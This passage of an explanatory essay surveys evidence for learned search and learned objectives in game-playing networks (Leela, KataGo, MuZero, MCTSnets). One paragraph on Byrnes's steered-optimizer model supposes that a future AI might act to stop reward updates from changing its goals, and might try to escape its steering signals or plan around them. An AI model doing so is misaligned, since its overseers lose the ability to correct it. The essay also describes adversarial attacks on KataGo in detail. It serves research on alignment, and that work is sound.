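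Cruz altered each board to spoil both lines, then patched one square at a time. Patching the square of one line's follow-up often raised the odds of the other line's first move. The network's probability of starting one line therefore depends partly on what would happen three moves into the other. The experiment is close to the one suggested for MuZero's root state, and an internal search would produce this result.

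Part of this effect arises because the probabilities of all moves add up to 1, so lowering the score of B's first move raises the probability of A's. The network may score each first move from that move's own line and compare the moves only in the last step, which turns scores into probabilities. Every policy network has that step, including one that does not look ahead at all.

But a basic search only has to work out where each option leads, score the options and pick the best one. If the network does this, the score of each first move should depend on that move's own follow-up, and Cruz's patches indicate that it often does. The layer-12 head also appeared to carry information back within each line separately, with little exchange between lines.

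This is reasonable but not strong evidence for a very small search, two lines wide and three moves deep, in some positions. The four groups of puzzles in the patching results contained only 36, 111, 49 and 71 examples, and the effects were smaller than in puzzles with one line. The experiment also covers only the solver's choices. A proper chess search also compares the opponent's replies and assumes the best one, but Cruz had to exclude positions in which the reply was in doubt. Cruz writes that the results can't show whether the network is truly planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

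### Correct moves that the last layer overrides

Sandmann and colleagues asked whether the look-ahead determines the move the network finally chooses. They switched off all the layers after a given point and let the network's output stage pick a move from what it had so far. They did this at every layer and entered the resulting chess players in a tournament. The rating rose from 351 for the bare input to 993 at layer 5, barely changed until layer 11, and then climbed steeply to 1356, 1670 and finally 2268.

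One puzzle illustrates how the preferred move changes across layers. Black can force mate by sacrificing a knight on g3, which White must take, and then moving the rook to h6. The earliest readings favour queen moves and then captures. The knight sacrifice leads at layer 6 with 27 percent, a losing queen check replaces it at layers 9 and 10, and the rook move to h6 leads at layer 12 with 52 percent. The final network gives the knight sacrifice 88 percent. Sandmann and colleagues describe the rook move at layer 12 as a positional idea, but it is also the mating move, played too early. The network may have found the follow-up before connecting it to the sacrifice, though a single position can't show that.

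In many other puzzles, the right move ranks first in some middle layer but not in the network's final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of them, along with 23,601 puzzles that the full network solves. The solution to a forgotten puzzle involves a sacrifice in 87.3 percent of cases and ends in checkmate in 45.6 percent. In 68.3 percent of cases, the network plays a quiet move instead.

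Luck probably doesn't explain most of the forgotten puzzles, although with so many layers, some would pick the right move by chance. In 63.4 percent of these puzzles, the right move still ranked first just before the last feed-forward step, so that step alone removed it. The researchers also repeated the earlier look-ahead experiments on these puzzles. Patching gave the same pattern with somewhat smaller effects, and the probe identified the follow-up move's square with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent on solved puzzles.

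To estimate how often the correct move depended on look-ahead, the researchers tested 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching showed look-ahead and the correct move still led at the second-to-last layer. Cutting the layer-12 weight that links the follow-up to the first move cost the correct move its lead in 29.9 percent of these puzzles, compared with 9.8 percent when they cut the other 4,095 weights in the same head. When they cut both the layer-12 weight and the matching weight in a head in the next layer, which partly duplicates the link, the 29.9 percent rose to 44.4 percent. These are minimum estimates, because the information can take other routes, but many of the forgotten solutions could still have come from something simpler than look-ahead.

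### A preference for safe play

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe moves. To measure this, they used the hand-written scoring terms of Stockfish 8, an older chess engine, which put numbers on concepts such as king safety and threats. If move $m$ changes a concept's score by $\Delta c_m$ and a layer gives that move probability $\pi(m)$, the layer's preference for the concept is

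$$\sum_m \pi(m)\,\Delta c_m.$$

In 10,000 positions from games between engines, the early and middle layers gave more weight to moves that created threats and exposed the opponent's king. The late layers gave increasing weight to moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

The researchers then tried to reverse this shift by steering. For each concept, they found the direction in the network's activations that most increased the preference, and pushed the activations along or against it. The best setting, applied at the second-to-last layer, put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6 to about 92.4 percent, gaining 519 puzzles and losing 129. It also recovered 71.7 percent of the separate forgotten set, which the researchers had not used to choose the setting. Random directions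 had much less effect.

This is good evidence that a preference for caution helps to suppress the solutions. But the 71.7 percent figure doesn't show that steering only uncovered answers that look-ahead had already found, because puzzles tend to reward aggression, and the same steering also solved 34.4 percent of the general puzzles that *no* layer had solved before.

The preference for safety does not seem to be the learned objective that the fourth test requires. Although it is a standard inside the network that nobody wrote and that affects which move wins, a learned optimizer would use its objective to direct the search, and this preference seems to apply afterwards. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network towards aggression as early as layer 2, the middle layers changed little on the puzzles they recovered, and about three quarters of the gain appeared in the final layer. The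 steering changed how the network weighed its options at the end, with little sign that the network had looked for different ones.

### Does the value head know better?

The network has a second output, the value head, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. In 97.0 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the value head gave a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the move the network chose.

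The value head evaluated the positions after each move, so its input already included the first move. It gave an average winning chance of 75.6 percent after the right move, but only 21.6 percent in the puzzle position itself, where a draw was the most likely result. The policy and value outputs broadly agree when they receive the same position, so the results don't show that one part of the network computed the answer and another failed to use it.

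This still helps the full engine, because its tree search plays out moves and uses the value head to evaluate the resulting positions. Sandmann and colleagues ran the kind of search that produces Leela's training data on forgotten puzzles. On average, the search gave the right move 93.1 percent of its visits, and the right move was the most visited in 99.4 percent of the puzzles. If these positions had been in the training data, the network's target would have been the move it failed to choose. The override is therefore a mistake by the standard of the base objective. The researchers think it comes from a tendency that works in ordinary games and carries over to unusual positions.

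They then ran the engine as people normally use it, with limits on how many positions it could evaluate. They compared the usual prior with one read from the second-to-last layer.

| Positions evaluated | Forgotten puzzles, usual prior (%) | Forgotten puzzles, second-to-last layer (%) | Solved puzzles, second-to-last layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 76.7 |
| 8 | 53.7 | 75.3 | 98.6 |
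| 32 | 78.3 | 86.4 | 99.6 |
| 128 | 92.0 | 94.8 | 99.9 |
| 800 | 97.8 | 98.6 | 99.97 |
| 2,048 | 99.1 | 99.3 | 99.99 |

With the usual prior, the engine plays the right move in every solved puzzle with a single evaluation. The last layer therefore helps on those puzzles and hurts on forgotten ones, but enough search almost removes the difference. The engine recovers quickly on forgotten puzzles partly because the prior still gives the right move a median probability of 16 percent, so the search tries that move early and gets a good value for it.

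The search that generates training data missed the right move in 49 forgotten puzzles. In most of them, the value head rated the position after the right move as losing, so the search stopped exploring that move. The hand-written search can correct a bad prior much more easily than a bad value.

### Separate pathways for different moves

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a larger Leela network called BT4. They trained simpler replacements for its layers, in which only a few features are active on each square. Many features have a recognizable meaning, such as "the opponent's rook defends this square". They switched features off one at a time to see which affected a move, and linked the important ones into what they call a reasoning pathway.

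They traced the same puzzle that Jenner and colleagues used, in which a knight is sacrificed on g6 and a rook gives mate on h4. The pathway for the knight move included a group of features on h4 for a rook attack, and attention features carried this information back to g6. A different method, applied to a different network, thus gave broadly the same result.

Lin and colleagues also compared the pathways of the network's top two moves. They took the 100 most important features for each move and divided the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across both sets. The overlap averaged 7.05 percent, which means the two moves shared about 13 of their 100 features. It fell to 1.63 percent when the network strongly preferred one move and rose to 13.7 percent when both moves started from the same square.

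They conclude that the network reasons about candidate moves in parallel. This fits Cruz's finding that information travels separately within each line. But the network's design encourages separation, because it scores each move from that move's own two squares. Separate reflexes for particular moves could also produce little overlap. The result shows where the network processes different moves, but not whether that processing involves their consequences.

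One of their positions counts against any claim that BT4 searches reliably. White can checkmate immediately by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8 percent. It gives 35.8 percent to a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1 percent to another queen capture.

The mate works because White's bishop on d3 supports the queen and Black's rook on f7 doesn't defend h7. Lin and colleagues found features for both facts inside the network. When they copied the feature for the rook's defence onto h7, as if the rook defended that square, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3 percent.

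They then removed White's own pawn on g2, which has no part in the mate, and the probability rose to 91.7 percent. Switching off the feature that detects this pawn had almost the same effect. Lin and colleagues think the pawn makes White's queen and king seem well protected, which makes the network favor a more conservative move. A search that checked whether each move gives mate would have ranked the queen move first with or without the pawn. If the other two captures also win, though, the mistake is less serious, because Leela's search rewards winning and gives at most a small bonus for winning quickly.

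The position is also unusual. Without any tree search, BT4 solved 99.6 percent of a sample of 20,000 Lichess mate-in-one puzzles.

### Could it all be tactical heuristics?

Pattern recognition could explain much of this without any search. Suppose the network has learned thousands of tactical patterns, including one for giving up a knight on g6 when a rook can reach the h-file. Recognizing that pattern would depend on h4, so patching h4 would disrupt it. A probe could also decode the rook move, because the pattern includes the square where the rook lands.

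The best argument against the purely heuristic reading is that the network reuses the same components across different positions. The rook heads matter mainly when the follow-up is a rook move. The layer-12 head is used in many different combinations and at several points in a line. Thousands of independent patterns wouldn't require shared components that compute where a piece could go next and carry the result back. A network that builds its answer from such components performs part of a search, even if patterns determine which lines it follows.

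Other findings favour the skeptical view. The network relies on different heads for lines that end in mate and lines that don't, and in some types of puzzle no single head stands out. Cruz also looked for puzzles of the sacrificial type in which the layer-12 head is most active, but with two different first moves that each force mate in two. Lichess's 4 million puzzles included none, so Cruz built some by hand. Even in fairly simple ones, the network sometimes chose neither mate. A general search procedure should find the second forced mate as easily as the first, but a network relying on stored patterns would have trouble with a position unlike any in its training.

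BT4 also does worse as the decisive line gets longer. Its accuracy falls from 97.0 percent for mate in two to 89.0 for mate in three, 77.6 for mate in four and 70.7 for mate in five. An internal search would show the same decline, but longer mates are probably also harder to recognize without search. A mate in five takes nine moves, counting both sides, which is further ahead than Cruz could find any look-ahead in the smaller network, so heuristics probably account for many of the mate-in-five solutions.

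Both kinds of failure occur, so Leela's network most likely mixes heuristics with search-like pieces, as *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicted for feed-forward networks. The search-like pieces contribute to its choice of moves in sharp positions, where the network passes the first two tests clearly and the third more tentatively. No experiment has found an objective that directs these pieces, and in thousands of puzzles a general bias toward safe moves outweighed the move they supported.

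## Can a value function search, or hold an objective nobody chose?

A planner uses the value function to compare states it has no time to explore further. An unplanned objective could enter the agent in two ways. The value network might run a small search of its own to make better predictions, which would make it a possible learned optimizer. Or it might do no search but rate some states too high or too low. The hand-written planner would then steer towards states that nobody meant it to seek, following an objective produced by training.

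### Why imitating a search could pay

A value function that learns from search-guided games gains by detecting the wins that the search would find. A small calculation shows how much. Suppose 100 positions look alike to a network that only recognizes patterns, but 10 of them contain a long forced win for White. From the other 90, White wins half of the games. If the players' search always finds the forced win, White wins every game from those 10 positions. A network that can't pick them out does best by predicting a 55 percent chance for all 100. Its average squared error is then higher than that of a network that can pick them out by

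$$0.1\times 0.9\times(1-0.5)^2=0.0225.$$

If weaker players found the forced win only half the time, White would win 75 percent of the games from those 10 positions, and the difference in error would shrink to $0.09\times 0.25^2$, or about 0.0056. So detecting the win reduces the network's error four times as much when it trains on games between good searchers, whether it follows moves or recognizes a pattern.

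The policy network gets a more detailed training signal than the value function. A game of 100 moves gives it 100 different sets of visit counts to match, while the value function gets the same final result for all 100 positions. KataGo, a superhuman open-source Go program, also trains its network to predict the opponent's next move and which player owns each point on the board, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022). KataGo uses these predictions only to speed up training, not in play. But they encourage the layers shared with the value function to represent the future, so finding future moves there with a probe would be weak evidence of an unplanned search.

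### What Leela's value head misses

There is little direct evidence about whether value networks search. The best test comes from Sandmann and colleagues, who compared the chess network Leela's value estimate for a position with its estimates for the positions one move later. The simplest possible search would try each move, evaluate the result and take the best. In several puzzles the value head clearly fails to do this:

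| Winning move | Estimated chance of winning before the move (%) | After the move (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Queen sacrifice that leads to mate on the back rank | 12.3 | 100.0 |
| Rook sacrifice that wins material | 4.5 | 97.9 |
| Queen sacrifice that forces mate in two | 8.3 | 99.3 |

All three are forgotten puzzles, so the policy network's final output misses the win as well.

Sandmann and colleagues found that the value head behaves more like an average over the moves the policy network would play. For a player who chooses move $m$ with probability $\pi(m)$, the value of a position should equal

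$$V(s)=\sum_m \pi(m)\,V(s_m),$$

where $s_m$ is the position after the move. Across 8,648 forgotten puzzles, the value head gave an average winning chance of 21.6 percent, and the right-hand side of the equation gave 23.0 percent. More than half of that 23.0 percent came from the winning move, to which the policy network still gave an average probability of 16.9 percent.

This agreement doesn't require the value head to consider any moves. A network that had learned how often similar positions are won would also be right on average. The match can be poor in individual positions. In the back-rank puzzle, the policy network gave the winning move a probability of 28.7 percent, so the average should have been at least that high, but the value head's estimate was 12.3 percent.

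The result also counts against the idea that the value head has learned to imitate the tree search. On these puzzles, the search gives the right move 93.1 percent of its visits, and the value head puts the winning chance after that move at 75.6 percent on average. A good prediction of search-guided play would be around 70 percent, but the value head's average before the move is 21.6 percent. However, positions like these probably never occurred in training, and Sandmann and colleagues selected them because the policy network fails on them. On the puzzles that the policy network solves, the value head lags by less, averaging 63.0 percent before the winning move and 88.6 percent after it.

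The value head could still perform a partial search, because it shares its layers with the policy network and could use the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found there. An experimenter could repeat their patching experiments and check whether the estimated winning chance falls. To test whether the value head compares alternatives, the experimenter could then spoil only the second-best line. The estimate should barely change if the value head takes the best option, but should fall if it averages over likely moves.

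The ladder in Go is a natural case for look-ahead. One player keeps threatening to capture a group of stones while the other extends it diagonally across the board. The outcome can depend on a single stone on the far side, and human players work it out by following the sequence in their heads. Haoxing Du's *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023) traced how Leela Zero, a Go program, judges ladders and found that it relies on a very small subset of the network's components. But a ladder has almost no branches, so a network could judge it by passing information along the diagonal, without comparing alternatives. KataGo's developer supplied information about ladders as an input instead of leaving the network to work it out.

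The recurrent Sokoban network also estimates its future reward, but researchers saw no sign of separate estimates for competing plans. No experiment has yet shown a value function that passes the third of the four tests.

### A planner whose goals are learned

A value function can give an agent the wrong goal without searching, because the planner does the searching. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Hubinger and colleagues, focuses on cases where training finds the whole optimizer. *Mesa-Optimizers vs "Steered Optimizers"* (Byrnes, 2020) instead describes programmers writing an algorithm that learns about the world, plans and acts. A second part of the program monitors this algorithm and is meant to steer it, in the simplest case by sending rewards. The planning algorithm learns what tends to bring reward and adopts those things as goals.

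Byrnes thinks the human brain works roughly like this, with the neocortex planning and older parts of the brain steering it. Someone who tries a new food and loves it acquires the goal of eating it again, and may plan a trip to a different shop to get it. Programmers might prefer to write the goal directly into the code, but Byrnes argues that this may be impossible for an algorithm that builds its world model from scratch. At the start it has no concept of a paperclip, for example, so a goal about paperclips would have nothing to refer to.

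In *My AGI Threat Model*, a later essay on AGI (AI with broad, human-like abilities), Byrnes located these goals in a value function that rewards keep updating. The value function rates concepts in the world model, and the planner pursues whatever it rates highly. The ratings could go wrong because different value functions may fit the same history of rewards, an update may credit the wrong thing for a reward, or a concept's meaning may change as the world model improves.

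Byrnes first described the danger as a value function that differs from the reward function. A commenter objected that the two should differ. If an agent gets reward for being high up, the top of a slide brings a large reward now but has a low value, because the agent is about to be at the bottom. A value function is correct if each state's value equals the expected reward from the next step plus the discounted value of the state that follows. Byrnes accepted the correction.

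MuZero and TD-MPC2 have the same basic structure, a hand-written planner that relies on learned values. Their developers normally stop training them before use, but Byrnes expects future systems to keep learning as they act. Such a system might foresee that a reward would change its goals and try to prevent this, much as a person avoids a drug for fear of addiction. One commenter on the 2020 essay suggested that a system with the wrong goals might make a clumsy attempt to escape steering before it was strong enough to succeed. Byrnes replied that by the time it understood the steering signals, it might also be able to plan around them. Nobody has tested either prediction on a system of this kind.

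Experiments provide evidence that a value function can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents still avoided the obstacles but mostly ignored the coin and ran to the end.

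The policy network had learned to move right instead of seeking the coin, while the value function had learned to give high values to the wall at the end. These were model-free agents whose policy network chose every action, so the value function's mistake had no influence after training. In an agent like TD-MPC2, the planner would use those values to compare plans and could find a skilful route to the wall, whereas randomly wrong values would only make it play badly.

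When even 2 percent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents went for the coin much more often. The reward was the same, but going to the wall no longer always earned it.

### When the policy and the value contradict each other

AlphaZero's policy and value outputs can also disagree. The loss scores them separately and has no term for their agreement. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, checked how much this matters in games small enough for a computer to solve.

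One study compared the estimate of AlphaZero's value network with the true result for every legal tic-tac-toe position. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, so a squared error above 1 in a won position means the network predicts a loss. Some errors exceeded 3.5, which means the estimate was close to the opposite of the true result. The errors were largest in positions that AlphaZero had rarely or never visited in training. In one example, the policy network picks a winning move while the value network predicts a loss.

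AlphaZero still played optimally with its search switched on, and Grupen and colleagues say that the search masks the faults. This makes sense in tic-tac-toe because even 25 simulations per move can often reach the end of the game, where the rules determine the true result. A later version of the study, in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), showed that the policy network played sub-optimally without the search.

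Grupen and colleagues looked for neglected positions in larger games by making AlphaZero play against itself and always choose the move its search ranked lowest. After 100,000 games, they had collected 10,241 endgame positions with large value errors in a 4×4 version of tic-tac-toe and 52,768 in Connect Four. The average squared errors were 2.63 and 2.36, respectively. A squared error of 2.63 in a won position corresponds to an estimate of about −0.62 instead of 1. These figures show how large the errors can be but not how common they are, because the researchers kept only positions with large errors.

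Their measure of disagreement is less convincing. They turn the values of the positions after each move into a second set of move probabilities,

$$\pi_v(a)=\frac{e^{v(s_a)}}{\sum_b e^{v(s_b)}},$$

and calculate how far the search's probabilities diverge from them. But even perfect values can't produce a confident choice here. If one move wins and five lose, the formula gives the winning move only 60 percent. A search that gives it 100 percent, which is correct, gets a divergence of about 0.52 instead of 0. This may be part of the reason why a version of AlphaZero that trained from random positions, and had very accurate values, still scored badly on the measure. The examples in which one output picks a win and the other predicts a loss don't depend on it.

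Two changes to training reduced both problems. AlphaZero sometimes had to choose its moves from the value network alone, and it also trained on rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped copies of positions for which its value estimates were least consistent. On the difficult 4×4 positions, the average error fell from 2.63 to 1.20 and the divergence from 1.41 to 0.33.

Grupen and colleagues suspect that these faults also explain why strong Go programs lose to some very weak opponents. Poor value estimates in unfamiliar positions probably contribute. Contradiction between the policy and value outputs is a less likely cause, because in the best-known failure both are wrong together.

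### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

Wang and colleagues discovered that failure by training programs, which they call adversaries, solely to beat KataGo. Each adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights. It used the network to predict KataGo's replies during its own search, and it learned only from its own moves.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search. When KataGo used eight visits per move (one visit is one simulation), this adversary won only 15 percent, but another that simulated KataGo's whole search still won 88 percent. Wang and colleagues then added a hand-written rule against early passing, and the first adversary lost its next 1,000 games.

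The second adversary, which trained against KataGo with this rule, found a more serious weakness. It places a group of stones, lets KataGo surround the group with a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. Against KataGo without the passing rule, it won 97.3 percent of games at 4,096 visits per move, a level at which the researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any human. Training the adversary took about 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo.

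The adversary loses to human amateurs. But a Go expert among the researchers learned the trick from its games and, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 percent of the time. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would be virtually certain to beat anyone.

For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's value estimates put its chance of winning above 99 percent. They often drop sharply only one move before the capture. If every move seems to lead to a win, the search has no basis for preferring the one that would save the ring until it looks far enough ahead to find the capture.

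More search helps, but slowly. Wang and colleagues took ten lost games and went back to the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. They then let it search for longer:

| Visits | Positions in which KataGo preferred a winning move |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

The adversary can adapt by setting deeper traps. When KataGo searched relatively little, its decisive mistake came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture. In games it lost to a more fully trained adversary while using 10 million visits per move, the average was 8.4 moves. That adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games against KataGo at 10 million visits, a setting at which choosing one move can take more than an hour on good home hardware. In five positions from games KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, it still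 chose a losing move after a billion visits.

### What the defences achieved

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the resulting networks and two other defences. They trained new adversaries against each:

| Defence | Adversary's win rate (%) | KataGo-style program's visits per move |
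|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 network | 65 | 4,096 |
| The same with more examples, May 2024 network | 56 | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of training against new adversaries | 42 | 65,536 |
| A vision transformer instead of a convolutional network | 78 | 65,536 |

All four winning strategies in the table involve rings. A fifth adversary instead got the December 2023 network to give away two stones for no benefit in a position where it then could not legally recapture. This worked in 91 percent of games at 512 visits but became much less effective with more search.

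The defences did make attacks harder. In the nine-round experiment, the program learned to win more than 95 percent of games against each adversary it trained on. An adversary that started from an earlier point and had not played the intermediate versions won 81 percent of games against the final program at 512 visits, but only 4 percent at 4,096. The last adversary in the series did much better at high visit counts, as the table shows, and its training took 26 percent of the defended program's computation. It still captured a ring, with a slightly different arrangement of stones inside. Tseng and colleagues note that the changes make little difference to a human defender, so the program seems to have learned particular arrangements instead of the general danger.

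Before these experiments, KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring points, learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails for large groups. The vision transformer can connect distant points directly, yet it had the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues therefore think self-play is a more likely cause. When a program plays only against itself, its opponent has the same blind spot and rarely exploits it, so the value function is trained on few games in which a ring is captured.

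KataGo's value function systematically misestimates the safety of rings, and the planner acts on this error with great skill. But it would be a stretch to say that KataGo has acquired a goal of building rings, because its error is about whether they are safe, whereas the CoinRun value function treated the wrong thing as the destination.

### A wrong prior and a wrong value in the same search

A small example shows why a tree search recovers from a bad prior more easily than from a bad value. The search chooses between two moves using MuZero's PUCT formula, with the constant held at 1.25 and untried moves scored as 0. Move A has a true value of 0.4 and a prior of 0.95, and move B has a true value of 0.6 and a prior of 0.05, so the policy network strongly favours the worse move.

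The search starts with A. After $n$ visits, all to A, the scores are

$$A:\ 0.4+1.25\times0.95\times\frac{\sqrt n}{1+n},\qquad B:\ 0+1.25\times0.05\times\sqrt n.$$

A's bonus shrinks while B's grows. At $n=73$, A still scores higher, 0.537 to 0.534. At $n=74$, B scores higher, 0.538 to 0.536, so the search tries B. If the value function correctly returns 0.6, B's score jumps to 0.87 and the search keeps choosing it for almost 100 simulations. B overtakes A in total visits soon after the 148th simulation.

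Now suppose the value function wrongly assigns 0.3 to B and to every position the search reaches after it. The search first visits B at the same point as before, then visits it again immediately because B's bonus is still large. B's score then drops to 0.48, below A's 0.54, and the search returns to A.

| Simulations | Visits to B if its value is right | Visits to B if its value is misread as 0.3 |
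|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 26 | 2 |
| 200 | 120 | 4 |
| 800 | 635 | 12 |

Those few visits can still correct the search's estimate of B if the error is shallow. If the value function scores the first position after B at 0.3 and the next at 0.6, B's average rises to 0.45 on its second visit, which is above A's 0.4, so the search stays with B. If it scores the first $m$ positions along a single line at 0.3 and later ones at 0.6, B's average after $k$ visits (with $k$ at least $m$) is $0.6-0.3m/k$, which exceeds 0.4 once $k$ exceeds $1.5m$. An error that lasts for six positions therefore takes at least ten visits to overcome, and more if the opponent has several plausible replies, because the visits then spread across different lines.

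More search adds those visits slowly. As long as B looks worse than A by 0.1, its visits grow roughly with the square root of the total, so 100 times as much search gives B only about 10 times as many. B gets around 55 visits in 10,000 simulations and around 617 in a million. KataGo's search differs in its details, but the example shows how a value error several moves deep could persist even in a very large search.

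A bad prior can delay a move for a long time too. If B's prior were 0.005, the search would first try it after about 4,500 simulations instead of 74. But a billion visits would be enough to try almost any move. By the same formula, a move would need a prior below about 0.003 percent to stay untried for that long, even if the alternative looked like a nearly certain win. The prior for the first move alone is therefore unlikely to explain the five positions that KataGo misplayed after a billion visits. Poor priors further along the line may have contributed, but the value function must have kept returning bad estimates to the search.

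### When search repairs an error and when it makes it worse

Search can correct a wrong prior if it has enough simulations to try the neglected move and the value function rates the resulting position as good. Both conditions usually held in Leela's forgotten puzzles. Search can also correct a wrong value if it soon reaches the end of the game or positions with better estimates. AlphaZero's search gets exact results at the end of the game, but MuZero has only learned predictions at every depth, so a deeper search may run into new errors.

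The direction of the error also matters. A move that looks worse than it is gets few visits, so the search gathers little evidence that could correct the error. A move that looks better than it is gets more visits, which quickly expose the error if it shows up a move or two later. But if the overestimate persists in later positions, the search makes the error more consequential. Suppose ten moves are all worth 0.5 and the value function consistently rates one of them 0.7. Choosing at random would pick that move one time in ten, but a thorough search would pick it nearly every time. Inside the tree, the search likewise prefers the continuations that the value function overestimates most. A learned procedure for proposing plans could exploit such errors even more effectively.

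Training can then reinforce the result, because the policy network learns to match the visit counts. With correct values and 800 simulations, B gets 79 percent of the visits, so training raises B's prior from 5 percent towards 79 percent. With the misread value, B gets 1.5 percent, and its prior falls. The program then plays B less often, so the value function is trained on fewer games that could show how good the move is. With only 50 simulations, B gets no visits even if its value is right, so training would push its prior towards zero (unless the program adds random noise to the priors, as AlphaZero does in training).

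An overrated move at least gets played, and training on a loss would lower the value function's estimate. But this correction requires an opponent that can punish the move. KataGo trained by playing itself, so its opponent also failed to detect the danger to the rings.

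## What changes when the search procedure is itself learned?

In MuZero and KataGo, training shapes the numbers that the search uses, but programmers wrote the rules for picking a branch, combining results and choosing a move. These rules can also be learned. As more of them are learned, it becomes harder to tell from the program's code what the search is optimizing for.

### A learned heuristic inside a hand-written search

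A\* (pronounced "A star") is a standard algorithm for finding the cheapest path to a goal. It keeps a list of positions that it has reached but not yet explored, and always explores the one with the lowest

$$f(n)=g(n)+h(n).$$

Here $g(n)$ is the cost of reaching position $n$, and the heuristic $h(n)$ estimates the remaining cost to the goal. In a maze, the heuristic can be the horizontal plus vertical distance to the exit. A good heuristic for a Rubik's Cube is much harder to write by hand, so researchers train networks to estimate the remaining cost.

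Agostinelli, Shmakov and McAleer (2021), in *A\* Search Without Expansions*, built a program of this kind called DeepCubeAQ. For every available move at once, its network estimates $q(s,a)$, the cost of making move $a$ in position $s$ and then solving the cube. The program builds on deep Q-learning, which trains a network to reduce an error of roughly this form:

$$\Big(q(s,a)-\big[c(s,a)+\min_{a'}q(s',a')\big]\Big)^2,$$

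where $c$ is the cost of the move and $s'$ is the position after it. The network therefore learns mostly from its own estimates one move later, and the solved cube, with a remaining cost of 0, anchors them. When the researchers added 1,872 composite moves, the set of moves became 157 times as large, but the search took less than 4 times as long.

Training here optimizes only the accuracy of the cost estimates. A network can rank positions well without comparing possible futures, although, like any other value function, it might learn to compare them to improve its estimates. Even a badly wrong heuristic has little effect on the goal of the search, because A\* stops only when a hand-written test confirms that it has reached that goal. TD-MPC2, by contrast, scores each short plan partly by the value estimate at its end.

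A wrong heuristic can still make the search slow or the solution too long. Suppose one solution takes 10 moves and another takes 12. Four moves into the shorter one, 6 moves remain, but the network estimates 9. A\* scores that position 4 + 9 = 13, so it finishes the 12-move solution first and returns it. An admissible heuristic, which never overestimates, guarantees that A\* finds a shortest path.

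DeepCubeAQ's predecessor, DeepCubeA, can solve the cube but doesn't have this guarantee, as *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search* (2026) points out. The paper's method trains heuristics to be admissible by reinforcement learning alone, without a set of known best solutions. In *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\**, Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025) designed a loss that discourages overestimates. On the Rubik's Cube, their heuristics were nearly admissible and guided the search much better than compressed tables of precomputed distances.

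### Learning where to look and what to remember

Guez, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Search with MCTSnets*, kept the outline of Monte Carlo tree search but replaced its formulas with networks. In place of visit counts and average values, an MCTSnet stores a vector of 128 numbers at each position in the tree, and four networks work with these vectors:

1. The *simulation policy* reads the vector at each position and chooses which branch to follow, until it reaches a new position.
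2. The *embedding network* gives the new position its first vector.
3. The *backup network* goes back up the path and updates each position's vector using the vector below it.
4. After the last simulation, the *readout network* turns the vector at the root into probabilities for the real move.

Guez and colleagues trained MCTSnets on Sokoban, using an exact simulator of the game. An ordinary tree search with about 2,000 simulations per move acted as the teacher. If $a^*$ is the teacher's move and $z$ stands for the branches that the simulation policy chose, the loss is

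$$-\log p(a^*\mid s,z).$$

Gradient descent can adjust the embedding, backup and readout networks directly. The simulation policy is harder to train because it either follows a branch or doesn't, so it learns by trial and error. Its reward for each simulation is the amount by which that simulation lowered the loss.

For example, suppose the network's answer changes like this over four simulations:

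| Simulation | Probability of the teacher's move | Loss | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.39 | |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1.61 | −0.22 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.29 |

The second simulation made the answer worse, but it may have led to the position that made the third so useful. Its total credit is therefore $-0.22+1.10\gamma+0.29\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ sets how much later improvements count. Training discourages the second simulation when $\gamma=0$ and encourages it when $\gamma=1$. In practice, values of $\gamma$ below 1 worked better, because the effect of one simulation on much later ones is hard to separate from noise.

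With 25 simulations per move, the MCTSnet solved 84 percent of levels. MCTS with a learned value function solved about 30 percent with the same number, and needed about 20 times as many simulations to match the MCTSnet. A version of MCTS that also had a learned policy solved about 65 percent. Choosing branches well was only part of the advantage, since an MCTSnet that chose them at random still performed reasonably.

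The simulation policy is the first component in this series that is trained to choose *computations*. Training rewards a simulation for bringing the final answer closer to the teacher's, whether or not the imagined moves are good. For example, simulating a bad move that looks good might help the search rule it out.

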